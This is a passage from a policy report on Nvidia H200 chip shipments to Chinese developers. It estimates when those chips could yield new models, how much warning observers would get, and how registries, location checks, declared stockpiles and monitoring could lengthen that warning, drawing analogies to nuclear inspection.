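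### Whether the chips have produced a model

None of the reports on the deliveries names a model trained on these H200s. ByteDance and Tencent did not answer Reuters' questions, and Nvidia has disclosed its sales but not how the chips are used.

A missing link is about what one should expect in early December 2026. If the first large batches arrived between July 14 and August 18, the estimates for 10,000 chips give these dates:

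| Case | Time from delivery | Model finished |
|---|---|---|
| Low: further training of an existing model | 2 months | Mid-September to mid-October 2026 |
| Middle: a new main training run | 7.5 months | Late February to early April 2027 |
| High: delays or a failed start | 15 months | Mid-October to mid-November 2027 |

The warning time has already passed only in the low case. ByteDance or Tencent could have released a model by now that benefited from the H200s, and outsiders would have seen it as an ordinary update. The most impressive Chinese release of the autumn, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on October 23 and came from further training, so the timing fits. But nothing else connects it to these chips, and no report names Moonshot as a recipient.

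The first models that could show the effect of a new main run are due from about March 2027, but the effect may be hard to see. Either company could complete a run of DeepSeek V4-Pro's size in about a month on its 10,000 H200s, but ByteDance and Tencent also have other chips, including some they rent abroad. If neither company says which chips it used, an analyst will not be able to tell how much the H200s contributed.

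### If Beijing let the whole stockpile in

Suppose Beijing approved all 600,000 chips at once, the American licences still held and the chips' owner was willing to ship. Approving that many would reverse Beijing's policy, since officials reportedly had less than a third of that number in mind in July. But Chinese companies badly want the chips, and the government could change its policy in a day.

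The factories have already made the chips, so most of the usual delay between order and arrival would be gone. Observers would see no surge in wafers or memory, and no flight from Taiwan. At eight chips per server, 600,000 chips fill 75,000 servers. If a lorry carries 50 servers, that is 1,500 loads across the border to Shenzhen, which a busy crossing could handle within a few weeks.

The supply of powered space would then limit how fast the chips could be installed. The whole stockpile needs 1.0 to 1.25 gigawatts, including cooling, and new capacity at Abilene came into service at about 78 MW a month, enough for some 56,000 H200s. The timeline below assumes that China as a whole adds capacity at that rate, that one company gets the first free halls, and that no company gets more than its licensed 100,000 chips.

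| Months after approval | H200s running | What developers could be doing | Likely signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Moving servers out of Hong Kong | Sellers' messages to customers, press reports, falling server prices |
| 1 | 56,000 | Serving users on the new chips and moving older ones to training | Higher usage limits; the first Chinese import figures |
| 2 | 112,000 | First company starts a main run on 100,000 chips; others improve existing models | Hong Kong's re-exports and the mainland's imports both jump |
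| 3 | 168,000 | First further-trained models ready | Better scores in coding and mathematics; Nvidia's accounts, if it owned the chips |
| 5 | 280,000 | First main run ends | New cooling equipment in satellite images |
| 6.5 | 364,000 | First new model finished | None, unless somebody talks |
| 7 to 8 | 392,000 to 448,000 | First new model released; several other companies part-way through their own runs | The model itself |
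| 11 | 600,000 | Last company's chips running | Working cooling systems at several sites |
| 15 to 16 | 600,000 | Last company finishes a new model | Several Chinese developers have improved within a year |

News of the approval would probably spread within days. The Financial Times needed at most five weeks to learn of 20,000 chips going to two companies, and this release would involve 30 times as many chips and perhaps ten companies. If observers recognised the release after two weeks, they would have six months before the first new model was finished and about ten weeks before the first further-trained models in the table. The ten weeks could shrink to perhaps six weeks if a company with a free data hall matched the two-month low case.

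Customs figures would confirm the size of the shipment. If all the chips crossed in one month, they would add about $23 billion to the mainland's imports, more than mainland China and Hong Kong together imported under the three computer codes in March 2025. That increase would be too large to mistake for ordinary growth. But the product figures would appear only 18 to 48 days after the chips crossed, or later if they crossed in January. By then, companies with free data center halls would already be running some of the chips.

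China could go faster than the table shows by filling several sites at once, and with enough empty halls all the chips could be running in three months. There is some reason to think finished halls are waiting for chips, as one building at Horinger may have been, but nobody outside China has published how many there are. The last chips could therefore start running anywhere from three months to two years after approval.

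The licences allow each company at most 100,000 chips, so no company could use most of the stockpile for a single training run unless the government made companies pool their chips. A 90-day run on 100,000 H200s would use about half the computation used to train Grok 4. That would be a large step for a Chinese developer, but it would not overtake the American leaders. It is more likely that up to ten companies would improve at about the same time, which would be easier to attribute to the chips than a jump by one company.

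A slow release would be much harder to see. Beijing could let the stockpile through in 60 batches of 10,000 chips. Each batch would be worth about $380 million, or 2 to 3 percent of what mainland China and Hong Kong imported in March or April 2025 under the three codes, which is too small to distinguish from normal monthly variation. Reporters might hear of some batches and miss others. The best public sign would then be in Hong Kong, where a stockpile that stopped growing while re-exports rose slowly would be running down. This would show over several months even if no single month stood out, but by then the earliest recipients could have finished training a model.

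If Nvidia owns the stockpile and maintains its halt, the chips cannot be released, whatever Beijing decides. Kress left open whether shipments would resume, so the first sign of a release might come from Nvidia rather than from China. Any change in the company's statement about licensed Hopper products would therefore matter, even if its next forecast still includes nothing for China.

### A possible second influx

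Chinese companies have also ordered a different Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500, which is weak enough for Nvidia to sell to China under the export rules. According to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of October 20, the three companies have ordered more than three million of the cards at about $11,400 each. Orders from all Chinese customers exceed six million.

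Few of these cards will arrive soon. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for, which comes to about 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. Another said Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), a less established source, puts expected deliveries to China by early 2027 at only tens of thousands. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the six million probably overstates demand as well as supply.

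Nvidia designed the RTX PRO 5500 for workstations, not for the large clusters that train leading models. Chinese data centres would most likely use it for inference, which could still improve Chinese models indirectly by freeing H200s and H800s for training.

The public learned of the order before most of the cards had been made. Later signs may be less informative than they were for the H200, because there would be no list of approved buyers and no official to tell Congress how many cards had shipped. Nvidia might also count a workstation card outside its data-centre revenue, so analysts who look for Chinese sales only in that figure could miss several billion dollars.

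## How much warning is enough to act on

By the middle estimate, the public learned of the first large H200 deliveries more than six months before ByteDance or Tencent could finish a new model. Whether six months is enough depends on how long a government takes to respond:

time to spare = warning time − response time

Response time runs from when a government recognizes the influx of chips to when its countermeasure takes effect. If a government has six months' warning but needs seven months to respond, it will be a month late.

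### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

A country that secretly diverts nuclear material from a power programme needs time to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls this the conversion time and uses it to decide how soon its inspectors must be able to detect a diversion.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
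|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials in unused compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, or thorium | 3 to 12 months |

These times are short because the IAEA assumes that the factories exist, engineers have already tested the process, and the rest of the bomb is ready.

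The same approach would set a strict deadline for chips. The low cases for the H200 apply to a well-prepared developer, which are two months for 10,000 chips and five months for 600,000. Observers would need to recognise the arrival of 10,000 chips in well under two months to leave time for a response. Chinese import tables show a shipment after 18 to 48 days, which is barely soon enough. Nvidia's quarterly accounts take 23 to 113 days, which would often be too late.

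The IAEA also has agreed thresholds for how much material matters, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent number of H200s, and any number would soon need revising because training runs keep growing.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a related idea, breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb if it abandoned its limits. Iran accepted restrictions meant to keep its breakout time at about a year, so that other governments could notice a breach and respond before Iran had the material.

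### Where chips differ from uranium

The comparison is strongest for supply, because chips pass through even fewer factories than nuclear equipment does. It is weaker once the chips have arrived.

Ordinary reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb, and inspectors can watch for that step. AI chips need no such step, so the same cluster can answer users' questions one day and train a model the next.

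Unlike Iran, which had no bomb in 2015, Chinese developers already have strong models and, counting rented chips, perhaps 2.7 million H100 equivalents. An influx of chips adds to what they have.

Finally, AI progress can speed itself up. A good model can write code and run experiments for its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not help engineers enrich more. So a deadline that was safe last year may be too long now, even if the number of chips has not changed.

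### A proposal to define an AI pause by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 applies the logic of the Iran deal to a pause in AI development. Governments would set the permitted level of AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from there to gravely dangerous AI. "Gravely dangerous" here means able to improve itself without human help or to help someone carry out a biological attack.

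One proposed minimum is a year of real breakout time, because institutions are slow and many hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The estimate needs to be longer than that to leave a margin for error, since it could be badly wrong if progress speeds itself up. A three-year estimate that is three times too long still leaves a year, while a one-year estimate with the same error leaves four months.

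The author thinks that fully self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the current pace, and would have developers destroy some of their newest models, including GPT-6, to meet this target. Tighter limits on chips could partly substitute for destroying models. A pause that permits a stronger model but halves the number of chips each owner may hold could have the same breakout time as one with a weaker model and the original chip limit. An undetected influx of chips would therefore shorten the breakout time directly.

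The target of two to three years depends on a guess about how much computation separates today's models from self-improving ones. Nobody knows that amount in the way that engineers know roughly how much enrichment a bomb requires.

The arrival of chips is likely to give less than a year's warning, since the first new model could be ready after seven or eight months. Only earlier signs, such as a building site, have given more than a year. But the new model may be nowhere near dangerous, so a government would not need a year's notice of every influx of chips.

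### How long governments have taken

| Problem | First known | American response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia designs the H800 to comply with export controls | March 21, 2023 | Sales barred on October 23, 2023 | 7 months |
| Chinese engineers use Nvidia chips in Malaysia | Press report, June 2025 | Remote-access rule in force on November 19, 2026 | 17 months |
| Megaspeed may be diverting chips | Investigation under way in 2024 | Trade blacklisting on November 23, 2026 | 23 to 35 months |

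None of these responses would have fit within the roughly six months of warning that the H200 reports gave. A lack of information did not cause the delay in the slowest one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export-control office. The department then put off the blacklisting for months, even though Treasury Secretary Bessent and others pushed for it.

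The delay mattered because Megaspeed was still receiving chips. Other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it after Nvidia put the company on a "do not sell" list in June 2025 (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

The same government acted very quickly in November 2026. The remote-access rule took effect less than two weeks after the Megaspeed scandal broke, and the blacklisting followed four days later. But a law firm's notice, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), calls the rule "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster says lawyers had generally expected parts of it. Officials can probably act within days only if much of the work is already done.

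Even a fast export rule can stop only future deliveries. Once the chips are in China, a foreign government has to rely on other responses, such as diplomacy or better defences at home. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of the year. On that estimate, the United States had about four months to strengthen its computer security. A six-month warning would be valuable for strengthening defences, even if it was too short to pass a new law.

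### Faster reporting of sales

The simplest way to lengthen warning is to shorten the publication lag by making sellers report sooner. If Nvidia had to report every large sale within a week, news that now takes 23 to 113 days would arrive 16 to 106 days earlier. IFP wants the Commerce Department to ensure that chipmakers know who their customers are and to collect this information in a registry. The registry would also shorten the recognition lag because, unlike a customs table, it would identify the buyer.

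A registry of first sales should cost little, since sellers already keep sales records. The main objection is that it would not track chips after they are resold. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until the scandal, told senators in December that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to, according to McGuire.

The November US rule on remote access requires reports of only some sales. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip but would not require it to (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

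Rented chips need a different kind of report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers would give notice before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check that notice before granting access. Observers would then learn of a large training run before it started. The board considers this system technically feasible, but a developer could look for a chip provider in a country that does not take part.

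### Location checks

Smuggled chips leave the sales records, so finding them requires a check on the chips themselves. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

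maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the network may be busy.

The checks would shorten the recognition lag for smuggled chips, which in the Supermicro case took 9.5 to 11.5 months to become public. Nobody seems to have estimated the gain in months, but it is limited because the method reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored (Avellar, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). An honest buyer may need three months to install them, so officials would have no reason to worry about a silent chip before then. If they became suspicious after three months, they would learn of a case like Supermicro's 6.5 to 8.5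 months sooner than the public did. In the middle case, they would have 4.5 months of warning, while the public had none.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software version of location verification would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET's researchers also compared timed signals with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Tavenner, one of those researchers, explains that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did, though inspections would still be used to follow up on suspicious results.

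The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has questioned whether the checks would work, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia has also warned against back doors and kill switches, but CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill does not require anything that could disable a chip.

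Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a better objection. A chip in Singapore has the same location whether it is serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one, so location checks do nothing about rented chips.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on exported chips, though the Commerce Department could choose inspections instead of timed signals. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the act would go into the Senate's annual defence bill with two other chip bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures on December 3. McGuire expects Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year.

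Even then, the Commerce Department would have a year to impose the first checks, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman calculates that stronger checks might take about four years. Unless the department acts before its deadline, location checks will give no warning of an influx before late 2027.

### Declared stockpiles

Nearly all countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check the declarations. A treaty could require the same for chips. Observers would then know each country's starting stock and could recognise additions to it. If countries declared every quarter and published within a month, observers would learn of new chips at most about four months after they arrived. That would be too slow for the fastest cases, but most chip smuggling has taken much longer to discover.

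Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections do, or less. But inspectors would first need a way to check chips without learning what their owners use them for. Baker also shows that relying on declarations is dangerous, because an early nuclear inspection system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting. A country that had smuggled in its chips would have a strong reason not to declare them.

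No agreement requires such declarations. IFP suggests that the United States use its AI talks with China to discuss how each side could verify the other's commitments. Nvidia could take a smaller step without a treaty by publishing a monthly count of its unsold H200s and where it stores them. Analysts would then know whether it owns the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, and they would see the count fall if the chips began to move.

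### Government monitoring of computing power

Governments can also look for the chips. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies track large foreign stocks of computing power with satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, human sources and supply-chain records. It wants one joint team to issue warnings. This would mainly shorten the recognition lag, since one analyst could compare a customs surge with an intercepted message the same day. IFP does not estimate how many months this would save. Small sites would still be hard to find.

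The export-control office has less capacity for this kind of work. Avellar says its small budget and outdated technology already hamper enforcement, and the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully solve the problem.

With a country's cooperation, inspectors could, for example, use meters in a data centre to record its power use and indicate whether the chips are training a model or serving users, which satellites cannot show. IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on such technology. According to the UN board, expert estimates for building checks into the chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". These tools are unlikely to help with the next influx of chips.

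Daley warns that better monitoring also makes spying easier. Even limited data about a cluster could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Countries would then share less, which would leave more doubt about whether they are following the rules.

### When false alarms use up the time gained

Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a full ban also argued that a country could muffle an explosion in a large cavern. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on assumptions nobody could settle. A government that wanted to avoid confronting China over chips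 could likewise keep asking for more evidence.

More monitoring can delay action by producing more alarms. Suppose officials check the locations of a million exported chips. The 10,000 that smugglers have taken don't reply, and neither do 2 percent of the rest, for innocent reasons such as repairs. Officials would get 29,800 alarms, of which only about a third would be real. If they could investigate 5,000 a month, they would need about six months to get through the list, and the location checks would have gained them little time. They could do much better by starting with buyers whose chips all went silent at once, since ordinary faults are usually scattered.

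A government can also save time by deciding beforehand what it will do. Daley recommends that countries agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences. Export officials could adopt a similar rule without a treaty, such as suspending licensed shipments for a month whenever imports rise above a set level and nobody can explain why. A false alarm would be tolerable, since it would delay about $800 million of sales at the pace of Nvidia's latest reported quarter. Responding in one month instead of seven would gain as much time as learning of the chips six months earlier.
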